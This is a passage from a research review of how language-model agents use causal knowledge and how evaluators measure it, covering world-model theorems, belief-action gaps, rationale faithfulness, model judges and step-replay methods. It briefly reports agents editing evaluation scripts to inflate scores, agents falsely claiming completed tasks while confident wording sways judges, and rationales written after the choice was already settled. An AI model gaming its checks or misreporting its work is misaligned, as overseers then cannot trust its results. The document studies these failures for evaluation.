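| Each fix once | 4.5 | 3.5 | 29% |
| Diagnostic test first | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

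The test now cuts the risk of damage from 29% to 5%, which could easily justify an hour's work. Agents that can experiment on a copy of the system avoid this problem and can again try things with little risk.

An unreliable check of success does similar harm. If the agent's check approves a wrong fix 10% of the time, and the agent stops at the first approval, the last column also gives its chance of stopping with a wrong fix. A longer search raises that chance, because each wrong candidate is another opportunity for a false approval. With 100 candidates instead of eight, an agent that tries each one once would stop at a wrong fix 90% of the time. *Arbor* (2026) warns that agents left alone for hours may even edit the evaluation script to inflate their scores, so its scaffold, not the agent, runs the benchmarks and correctness checks.

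Search can succeed without causal insight when there is a reliable way to check attempts. In the older puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle comes with worked examples, so a program can be tested on them before it produces an answer. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identify the *refinement loop* as the main theme of the 2025 competition, in which the top score was 24%. The loop improves a program for one puzzle over many attempts, using feedback on each. It doesn't need an explanation of why an attempt failed, as long as the feedback shows which attempts are better. The check is still incomplete, because a program can reproduce all the examples and get the final answer wrong.

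A check also helps only with the errors it detects, so feedback in the simulated kitchen corrected impossible actions but not latent failures.

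## Does an agent's causal knowledge drive its actions?

An agent can know what an action does and still choose badly, because having a causal model, stating it and acting on it are three different things. Suppose that restarting a web server empties its cache, a store of ready-made pages, so that the next visitors have to wait. At night this hardly matters, but at noon it does. An agent can have any one of the three without the others:

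- *Having the model.* In a separate conversation, the agent correctly predicts that a restart will slow the next visits. During the task it never mentions the cache, and it restarts the server at noon.
- *Stating it.* The agent copies "restarts empty the cache" from a manual into its plan. It can't work out what this means for visitors, and it restarts the server at noon.
- *Acting in line with it.* The agent restarts the server only at night, because every script it has seen does so. It never mentions the cache and couldn't predict what a restart at noon would do.

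More information about caches would help the agent that copied the manual, but not the agent that already knew about them. The agent that imitates scripts will do well until it works on a site whose traffic comes at night.

### Must a competent agent have a causal model?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems which imply that sufficiently competent agents must have learned a model of their environment. Both proofs show that an observer could work out this model just from knowing how the agent would choose in many situations, so whatever produces those choices must contain that information.

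Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision to earn a known payoff. They make three main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't change the things that the payoff depends on, just as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent still chooses well after someone intervenes on any part of the environment, or picks an intervention at random, as long as the agent knows what the intervention was.

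The paper proves that, for almost all such tasks, the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the payoff can be inferred from the agent's choices. The resulting causal model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally. If the agent does slightly worse, the model is approximate and may lack some weak causal links.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. In an invented example, an agent bets on whether a web page will be slow or fast and wins a point if it is right. An observer wants to know p, the agent's implied probability that the page is slow when the cache is off. She tells the agent that someone will switch the cache off with probability q, and will otherwise force the page to be fast. The agent should bet on "fast" when q is small and on "slow" when q is large. If it switches at q = 0.625, the two bets must be equally good there:

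0.625p = 0.625(1 − p) + 0.375, so p = 0.8.

By repeating this with the cache on, she can find out whether the cache affects the page's speed.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents whose actions do change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change. For every goal made up of at most n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

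√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.23 for goals with up to 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals with up to 101. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

This proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The observer asks the agent to press it ten times and to commit in advance to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The best choice is "more than r" when r is 6 or less and "at most r" when r is 7 or more, because 7 is the median number of openings. From the value of r at which the agent switches, the observer can estimate the probability to within about a tenth.

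The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, so its choices don't reveal the exact value of any of the probabilities.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) extends the theorem to agents that do well only on average and whose choices are partly random. He also proves that agents that can't see the whole state need a memory that distinguishes between histories with different likely futures.

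The models in these proofs cover what would happen if the agent took an action, which is what the formula for an action's contribution requires. Nayebi shows that they don't generally cover what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. In the earlier example of nightly restarts, the page was fast on 80 of 100 nights with a restart and on 78 of 100 without one. Even if these rates are exact, we can't tell from them how many of the 80 fast nights would have been fast without the restart. The number could be anywhere from 58 to 78.

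### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply only to agents that succeed across a very wide range of goals or changes. If an agent fails completely at even one of the required goals, δ is 1 and the formula puts no limit on the error. Few language-model agents have shown anything like the required competence.

Failure doesn't prove that an agent lacks a model. Richens and colleagues trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, yet a version of their method still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error. An agent can also fail because it plans badly with an accurate model.

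Success in a familiar setting is also weak evidence, because an agent can rely on what it already knows, as many did on Zhang and Li's questions about genes. The theorem about causal models requires an agent to choose well after the environment changes, and repeating what usually works doesn't show that it can.

Even when the theorems apply, they concern what information an agent has, not how the agent uses it. A giant table listing the right choice for every goal would satisfy them, because an observer could calculate the probabilities from the table. Only experiments can show whether an agent uses its model to plan, and Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't show this.

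### Knowing better and doing worse

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a *knowing-doing gap* in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Their main test was a *bandit* problem, in which a model has 50 button presses to collect as much reward as it can, without being told each button's average reward. The greedy choice is the button that has given the best rewards so far, which may leave a better one untried.

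The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 6.5 on average and the smallest tried four. The smallest also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the models more likely to repeat reasoning and actions that earned more reward. This increased exploration and narrowed the gap, although the models still explored less well than they could have. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on Qwen3 4B, as described earlier, perhaps because exploration leads to reward more directly in a bandit problem. The Gemma models are small and old, and by default they had only 256 tokens to reason and act, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

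A model can also use its abilities less fully in a large task than in a small one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score its abilities allow − random score).

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. To estimate what a model's abilities allow, the researchers tested each ability separately, then simulated an agent that applied them in the full task as well as the model had in the separate tests.

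In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it could measure only imprecisely. In the separate test, it had to estimate the height of one block. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and its measuring ability would allow 17 cm. The model then gains 1.5 cm over random towers out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

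Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, none of them in a thinking mode. Most scored below 1, especially on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then continued without doing so. That comes close to a breach of means-end coherence, since the model named a useful step, kept the goal and skipped the step. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

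The researchers describe this as a lack of motivation, but other explanations are possible. For example, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements. A model might also fail to see how the parts of a task fit together, although the researchers read the logs and found this was rarely the problem.

### Comparing beliefs with actions

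Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model as it acted. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid, and it could see the whole grid at every step. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions as follows:

1. They estimated the model's *beliefs* with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probes gave probabilities for the agent's location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. In separate queries, the researchers also asked the model about the grid directly.
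2. They estimated its *preferences* by assigning each state a value, choosing the values that made the model's actual moves as likely as possible. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning.
3. They calculated the expected value of each move under the estimated beliefs. The *belief-action gap* is the value of the best move minus the value of the move the model made.

Suppose the probes give the agent a 0.8 chance of being in cell A and a 0.2 chance of being in cell B. Moving left is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 0.8. Moving up is worth 0.2 from A and 1 from B, so its expected value is 0.36. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.44.

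The researchers compared moves that the model made after reasoning with moves that they forced it to make straight away:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Probe identifies the exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is right about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Estimated preferences predict the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

Reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its estimated beliefs and preferences, even though its location was harder to read with probes afterwards. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from the agent having a clearer idea of where it was.

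The gap is an average loss of value, so it doesn't show how often the model acted against its beliefs. In the three clearest cases, the model moved into a wall even though, when asked separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that this direction was blocked.

Some of the gap may come from errors in the estimated preferences, which could make a move that fits the model's real preferences look inconsistent. Before reasoning, the estimates predicted the model's moves only a little better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four moves. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, the same method predicted the *optimal* move 96.0% of the time but the model's actual move only 45.4% of the time. This suggests that information about the best move was available but often didn't determine the choice. However, a model that picks its moves partly at random, as this one did in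 the main experiment, is hard to predict whatever information it has.

A probe can also read information that has no effect on the choice. To look for effects, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning, edited either its activations or its text, and made it choose a move immediately:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Push the activations towards a chosen move | the model chose that move in 3.6% of cases |
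| Push them equally hard in a random direction | the model chose the target move in 3.6% of cases |
| Replace the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision | the model chose the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases |
| Add a sentence saying that the second-favourite move is correct | the model switched to it in 62.5% to 100% of cases, less often when it was more confident |
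| Add a neutral sentence | the preferred move changed in 9.6% of cases |

The text had far more influence than the edited activations. The model may still have used the information in those activations, since the edits covered at most 12 tokens and the model could still draw on all the earlier text, which may have favoured its original move.

### Changing the fact that should decide

A simpler test is to change the fact itself, as Zhang and Li did. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, turns this into a measure. *Causal state binding* is the degree to which an agent's action changes when the decisive information changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details do:

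binding = P(right action after a decisive change) − P(needless change after an irrelevant one).

Suppose an agent is about to email a customer. It should stop if the customer's record changes to show that she has withdrawn her consent, but not if the change is only a new office address. An agent that stops in 90% of the consent cases and changes course in 5% of the address cases scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates.

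In Jia's tests, the models chose from six responses, including two options, a veto and a deferral, and Jia chose the right response in advance. Qwen2.5-32B was right 99.8% of the time when it had the decisive information and 3.7% of the time when Jia removed it. In some of the tests, though, the decisive information almost stated the right response. A high score in those tests shows that a model can follow an explicit statement, which is much easier than drawing a conclusion from evidence, as Zhang and Li's agents had to do.

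Jia also tested whether binding predicts success at a practical task. Six models read 300 software bug reports and suggested which files to change. A model succeeded if its first three suggestions included a correct file and it met the task's constraints. Jia first predicted these successes from other information, such as which model it was, how confident it was, how long its rationale was and how well its repeated answers agreed. These predictions had an AUC of 0.873, meaning they ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3% of the time. Adding the binding score raised the AUC to 0.935.

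Binding therefore provides useful information that confidence and rationale length don't. But the result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that stronger binding would make a model more successful. Finding the right file is also only the start of a repair. "Causal" here refers to the experimenter's changes to the prompt, and the score doesn't identify the process inside the model that led to the choice.

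### Is the written rationale the real reason?

Plans usually come with reasons, but a model may write the reasons after it has settled on the plan. A rationale is *faithful* if it reports what determined the choice. Okcu and colleagues studied when the model settles on a move by interrupting its reasoning at up to 80 points and making it choose a move at each. They then found the point after which its preferred move never changed.

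In the median decision, the model's preference settled 49% of the way through its reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also wrote an explicit conclusion, and in all but one of these its preference had settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens. Okcu and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies, *Reasoning Theater* and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, which also found that reasoning models can settle on an answer well before they stop writing.

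The later reasoning may have been a real check even when it didn't change the model's choice, just as a person can check a sum and get the same answer. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would change at least once more.

The model had not chosen a move before it began to reason. At that point it gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a random choice among four, and its preference then changed six times on average before settling. The reasoning text clearly influenced the choice. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to that decision's move and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move.

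A rationale can influence an agent's choice, however, without faithfully explaining it. A sentence that the researchers inserted could change the move without giving any evidence for it. A rationale can also leave out something important, such as the agent's habit of recommending database indexes for every slow page. Because agents can update their beliefs without writing anything down, a missing reason doesn't prove that the agent had none.

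One reply to these doubts is that hard tasks force a model to rely on its written reasoning. If a problem has too many steps to solve without writing anything down, the model has to record intermediate results, and its answer then depends on them. Some evidence fits this. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so it evidently used what it had written. In the grid world, the model settled on its move 32% of the way through its reasoning in the shortest quarter of traces and 60% of the way through in the longest quarter. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, but the pattern suggests that more of the reasoning matters when a decision takes more work.

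The reply is more convincing for calculations than for justifications. A model may need to write out 40 moves to solve a puzzle, but it doesn't need to write "the database is the bottleneck" to suggest an index. Many of an agent's steps are familiar suggestions like this one, which it could have made without the stated reason. For those steps, rerunning the agent with different measurements, such as ones showing that the images are the bottleneck, would reveal more than reading its explanation more closely.

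## How can causal soundness be measured?

Most benchmarks record only whether the agent reached its goal, so they reward luck and overlook steps that did nothing or did harm.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counts the successes of customer-service agents in two ways. The ordinary count includes every run that reaches the right final result, while the stricter count excludes those in which the agent broke procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check.

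| Model | Shop, ordinary count | Shop, stricter count | Airline, ordinary count | Airline, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral beats Kimi-K2 by 7 points on the ordinary count but trails it by 11 on the stricter one. An agent that breaks procedure by skipping a check may still know exactly what its actions do. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Sahoo et al., 2026), a study of coding agents, comes closer to measuring causal soundness. It reports that 10.7% of passing runs involved faults such as blind retries, missing verification or disordered work.

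### Scoring a trace against a rubric

When nobody has a complete model of the world, a second language model, called a judge, can read the trace and score it against written criteria. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang et al., 2025) uses a separate judge for each criterion. The criteria concern how well an agent's goal, plan and actions fit together (GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action). The judges, all running Claude Sonnet 4, read 59 traces of research agents in which experts had marked 281 errors.

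| Criterion | What the judge looks for | Share of experts' errors caught | Share of flags that matched an expert's | Same score as a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Quality | a plan that would reach the goal with as few subtasks as possible | 71% | 37% | 70% |
| Tool Selection | the best available tool for each subtask | 97% | 65% | 87% |
| Plan Adherence | actions that follow the plan | 89% | 52% | 86% |
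| Tool Calling | valid inputs, preconditions met, results read correctly | 97% | 88% | 73% |
| Logical Consistency | steps that rest on earlier context | 83% | 76% | 88% |
| Execution Efficiency | redundant or superfluous steps | 93% | 76% | 36% |

A seventh criterion, Goal Fulfillment, covers whether the result satisfies the user.

Together, the six judges caught 267 of the 281 errors (95%) and correctly located 241 (86%) in the trace. A single judge with one general prompt caught at most 154 and located at most 138. The group caught all 129 errors that the experts rated high-impact, and most of the errors it missed were minor. But using six judges also creates more opportunities for false alarms, and nearly two thirds of the Plan Quality flags matched no error identified by the experts. Some of those flags were probably right, because Jia and colleagues found genuine errors that the experts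 had missed. The Plan Quality figures are also imprecise because only 14 errors fell under that criterion.

These criteria overlap only partly with causal soundness. Execution Efficiency comes closest to measuring whether each step was needed, but the judge and a person agreed on it only 36% of the time. Agreement was much higher on Logical Consistency, which includes whether anything earlier in the trace supports a step. None of the judges can establish that an action caused its effect, because they only read the trace and can't rerun anything.

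A narrower rubric leaves less room for opinion. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses one to score an agent's next step after an action that had no effect. The agent scores 2 if it recognises that nothing changed and adjusts, 1 if it adjusts without mentioning the lack of effect, and 0 if it continues as though the action had worked.

### How far to trust a model judge

Judge models tend to believe agents that sound as if they have completed a task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service runs in which the agent reported completing a task but the database showed that it hadn't. Five judge models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, tried to tell these runs from real successes. None exceeded an AUC of 0.65 with any prompt, where guessing would score 0.5. Confident closing phrases raised a run's completion score by 0.27 to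 0.36 whether or not the agent had completed the task. A simple classifier using only words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, though it had to be trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark.

Framing also affects judges' verdicts. *Context Over Content* (2026) kept 1,520 responses fixed and changed only one sentence in the judge's prompt, about the consequences of the verdict. The judges became more lenient and never mentioned the sentence in their reasoning. *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) found that a note asserting a particular fault swayed judges far more than a note asking them to check for it. The effect was largest when the note was attributed to an expert and used words like "definitely". Judges weren't always biased toward leniency. On four of five datasets, a false assertion of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false assertion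 of success. The reverse was true on the fifth, a set of software repairs.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how much of the run it sees. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in clean runs, and some of these faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the reply could not tell those faulty runs from the clean originals, but one that saw every step and was instructed to check them identified them all. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an agent had to heat a mug, and the judge gave little credit for walking to the microwave and opening it until it saw the rest of the run, where those steps made the heating possible. A judge that scores each step as it happens will therefore undervalue steps whose only use is to enable later ones.

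Anyone who uses a judge should measure its errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this by deliberately damaging a good trace, for instance by padding it with extra steps, and checking whether the judge prefers the original. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample for each new agent, because a judge's error rate can depend on the traces it reads.

### Removing a step and running again

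An evaluator who can save and restore the agent's environment can measure an action's contribution directly:

1. Save the state just before the action.
2. Let the agent take the action and continue to the end, many times over.
3. Restore the saved state, remove or replace the action, and let the agent continue the same number of times.
4. Compare the two success rates.

Suppose the web-page agent has added its index and is about to restart the server. In an invented test, 18 of 20 runs meet the target with the restart, and 17 of 20 without it. The restart seems to raise the success rate by 5 percentage points.

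But there were only five failures in all. If the restart made no difference and the failures fell at random, they would split three to two, one way or the other, about 66% of the time. The result is therefore likely even if the restart is useless, but it is also compatible with a useful restart, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −15 to +25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 85%, the evaluator would need nearly 700 runs on each side. With 20 on each side, the test can reliably detect only very large differences, such as a fall from 90% to 50%.

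The evaluator also has to decide what happens after the removal. If the agent is free to continue, it may restart the server on its next turn, so the test measures how well the agent recovers. Replaying the agent's remaining actions unchanged tests whether *this plan* needs the step, which is the sense of "needed" used here, but some of those actions may no longer be possible. In practice, the two approaches differ a lot. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first action, and the altered and original runs chose the same action at the next step only 28% of the time.

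### Finding the step that caused a failure

The same method can test explanations of failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collected 62 runs in which small models repeatedly failed at office work for an online shop, such as refunding late deliveries. Thirteen leading models each read every failed run, named one step and proposed a replacement action for it. The original agent then continued from each altered step five times.

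As a placebo control, the agent also continued five times from the same step with its *original* action, since agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, so without the placebo a worthless diagnosis would appear to fix more than a quarter of failures. After subtracting the placebo's success rate, Grok 4.7 raised success by 51.3 percentage points, GPT-6 Astra by 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 by 36.1, though Fable ran below its top reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction.

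In one run, the agent had paid a customer's refunds but sent a faulty email about them. Seven models rewrote the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund, and no continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original amount. Two Claude models intervened nine steps before the email by telling the agent to look up an order, and three of five continuations succeeded. A failure can therefore have several effective repairs, so a successful repair doesn't identify a single cause.

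Several other methods from 2025 and 2026 also rerun the agent. DoVer edits a plan or message at a chosen step and resumes the run from there. CausalFlow replaces a step and, where possible, re-executes everything after it. Who&When Pro inserts a known error into a run, so that the cause is certain. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reviews these methods and finds that none reports measuring how faithfully it restored the original state.

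In an experiment with an environment whose tools fail at random, copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically to one another in all 24 states tested. However, they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Some states cannot be restored at all, because nobody can unsend an email or return an outside service to an earlier state.

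Pakhomov and Nijkamp also object to the more common practice of reading finished traces and labelling the cause of failure, because a reader can't distinguish what caused a failure from what accompanied it. This objection applies to much of the evidence on why coding and cloud agents fail, including the "decisive errors" that Zhao and colleagues identified in hindsight. These labels are good hypotheses, which rerunning the agent could test.

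### Steps that back each other up

Removing one step at a time goes wrong when two steps do the same job, as with the kettle and the microwave. It also overcounts when two steps work only together. One remedy comes from game theory. The *Shapley value* of a step is its average contribution over every order in which the steps could join the plan. Here are both cases with invented success rates:

| | Neither fix | Index only | Cache only | Both | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
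|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either fix is enough | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 80 points | 40 points |
| Both are needed | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80 points | 80 points | 40 points |

In the first row, whichever fix comes first adds 80 points and the other adds nothing, so each fix averages 40 across the two orders. In the second row, the first fix adds nothing and the second adds 80, so each again averages 40. The Shapley values divide the credit sensibly, but they are the same in both rows, even though the agent could drop one fix in the first row and needs both in the second. An evaluator who wants to know which steps are needed should also report the removal results.

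*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates Shapley values for an agent's steps by sampling combinations of steps, since a 20-step run has more than a million combinations. In a synthetic test with two interacting steps and one irrelevant step, the method gave values of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the known answer. Shah hasn't validated it on real agents. *TRIM* (2026) uses a method for code that needs less computation. It tests whole groups of edits, then files, then single edits, to find those a patch doesn't need. Testing groups can reveal steps that can only be removed together, like the truck's two extra journeys.

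### Breaking the link between action and result

Psychologists who study animals change the world rather than removing a step from the plan. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine define an action as *goal-directed* if it reflects both knowledge of what the action causes and the value of the result. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes an experiment for each part of this definition.

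The experiment that tests for causal knowledge is *contingency degradation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then starts delivering food whether or not it presses. For example, food might follow half of all presses and at first never come without one, so ΔP, the difference between the two rates, is 0.5. ΔP falls to 0 once food is just as likely without a press. Food still follows half the presses, so a rat that only repeats actions that were followed by food would have no reason to press less. Rats do press less, which suggests that they keep track of what pressing causes.

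In the other experiment, *devaluation*, a rat learns that one action produces pellets and another produces sugar water. The experimenter lets it eat its fill of pellets and then offers both actions without delivering any reward, so the rat has to rely on what it learned before. A goal-directed rat favours the action that produced sugar water.

Most experiments with language models have broken the link more simply, by making an action stop working. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool and questions to answer within eight actions. In some runs, the tool returned only irrelevant paragraphs. The models judged 97% to 100% of these results useless, but even after five in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped to answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped once in 284 cases, although it was right 114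 times when the researchers forced it to answer at that point. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

An agent that always stops at the seventh step would look as if it had noticed the broken tool. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step, separating those with only useless results from those with an earlier useful one. An agent that stops because of accumulated failures should stop more often in the first group. For the four open models, the difference in how often they stopped was slightly negative (−0.02 to −0.11). When a program forced them to answer after five useless results, the difference was +0.33 to +0.37.

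Telling Qwen2.5-7B about its limit of eight actions raised its success rate from 19% to 33%, above the 24% it achieved under the forced rule. But success rates alone would not have shown that it and the other small models were now waiting for the deadline. When the researchers doubled the limit, the models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Agents had three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at any time, and the working group changed silently during a session. After a first switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns, but only a quarter of its tool calls went to the working group because it also called the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 66% and more often stuck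 to one group, whether or not it worked. Telling GPT-5.5 to reuse whatever had just worked and to switch after a failure raised its accuracy score from 0.14 to 0.86, so it could follow the changes but didn't do so by default.

Neither study tests what an agent does when the result occurs whether or not it acts. For the web-page agent, such a test would keep the page fast by some other means and check whether the agent keeps restarting the server. This would be harder than a test with a broken tool, because the agent would see no sign of failure.

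### Comparing with a known answer

Some tasks come with a human-written solution. In software repair, this is the *reference patch*, the change that fixed the bug. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAJEVAL, which compares a trace with the reference patch at three stages: the files the agent opened, the functions it read and the functions it edited. At each stage, recall is the share of the reference's items that the agent reached, and precision is the share of the agent's items that are in the reference. If the patch changes two functions and the agent reads 40, including both, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.05.

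The study applied this method to 16,758 traces from seven models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Qwen3. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with two of the three scaffolds, the stronger models had edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs. The share was lower on a benchmark with several programming languages, at 31% for GPT-5 in one of those scaffolds. In five failed runs, the agent had written the exact reference patch and then overwritten it. All five discarded patches passed the tests.

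TRAJEVAL records where an agent worked but not why. Low precision can mean that the agent read code aimlessly or that it sensibly ruled out other suspect code. A fix in a different place from the reference patch counts against the agent even if it works. Such fixes may be uncommon, since the successful models changed exactly the same functions in 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two of them solved, but those were the easier tasks. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, use the reference patch as a guide but rely on tests to decide whether a fix works. They describe an OpenHands agent whose fix worked but was less efficient than the human one.

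A task can also come with a partial answer, a set of rules that any correct plan must obey. *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PDoctor, a system that writes the rules first and then turns them into a request in English. For example, the rules might require the agent to restart a network service only after checking its status and diagnosing the fault. The agent works with dummy tools, and a program checks the order of its calls. PDoctor found thousands of errors by agents running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It doesn't need a complete model of the world, but it only tests whether an agent follows the stated rules, which the agent can do without understanding why the diagnosis should come first.

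### Which method answers which question

The table shows which of the four questions about an action each method in this report addresses: whether the action would have the expected effect (true), whether the plan needs it (needed), whether the agent had evidence for it (evidenced) and whether the agent chose it for the stated reason (operative).

| Method | True | Needed | Evidenced | Operative |
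|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | weak hint | no | no | no |
| Validator | yes, within its model | only by retesting with steps removed | no | no |
| Simulator that audits the final state | yes, including the side effects it models | no | no | no |
| Rules for the plan (PDoctor) | only what the rules cover | no | no | no |
| Reference solution (TRAJEVAL) | no | weak hint | no | no |
| Rubric and model judge | opinion only | opinion only | partly | no |
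| Graph of hypotheses and tests | no | no | yes, if the agent wrote it down | no |
| Coding of how the agent experiments | no | detects some wasted moves | shows whether tests could isolate a cause | no |
| Step removal and replay | effect on the goal only | yes, with enough runs | no | no |
| Changed evidence | no | no | partly | yes |
| Broken link between action and result | no | no | no | partly |
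| Probes and interrupted reasoning | no | no | no | partly |

No method covers all four, so an assessment has to combine several. For the web-page agent that added an index and restarted the server, a workable protocol would be:

1. Run the agent on a copy of the site with recorded traffic, and save the state before each change. Replay the run from a saved state with nothing altered, and confirm that the load times match.
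2. When the agent finishes, measure the load time with a tool it can't edit. Look for damage that the goal doesn't mention, such as missing data or slower updates to the indexed table.
3. List the effect that the agent claimed for each change and measure that effect directly. If the index was supposed to speed up a query, time the query before and after.
4. For each claim, find an earlier observation in the trace that supports it. If a model judge does the searching, have a person check a random sample of its verdicts.
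5. Replay the agent's changes without the index, without the restart and without either. Compare load times in seconds, which carry more information than passes and failures. If load times typically vary by 0.1 seconds between runs, 20 runs of each version will pin down the average difference to within about 0.06 seconds.
6. Make oversized images the bottleneck and start the agent afresh 20 times. Do the same with the original bottleneck and an irrelevant change, such as new colours. The agent should turn to the images in the first set and keep the index in the second.
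7. Keep the page fast by other means, give the agent the load times with and without restarts, and see whether it stops restarting the server.
8. Report a separate result for each of the four questions, with the number of runs behind it. An average would let an agent that is good at finding fixes hide the fact that it never checks whether they are needed.

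## What makes agents' plans causally sounder?

Developers can try to improve an agent's plans by adding a program that checks them, giving the agent causal information, changing its procedure or training the model differently. Most tests of these methods measure only how often the agent succeeds, so they provide indirect evidence about causal soundness.

### Letting a planner write the plan

A language model that plans badly may still describe a task well. Planner-assisted systems use the model for the description and leave the search to planning software. The system in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* works as follows:

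1. A language model reads the task in English, lists its objects, goals and constraints, and turns the list into PDDL files.
2. A planner searches for a plan, and a validator checks the result.
3. The model reads the error logs and chooses a repair, such as fixing the syntax or looking for constraints that it left out. It can also write its own instructions for an unusual repair. The system has a budget of four rounds.
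4. The model translates the final plan back into English.

The benefit depended heavily on the model:

| PlanBench dataset | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
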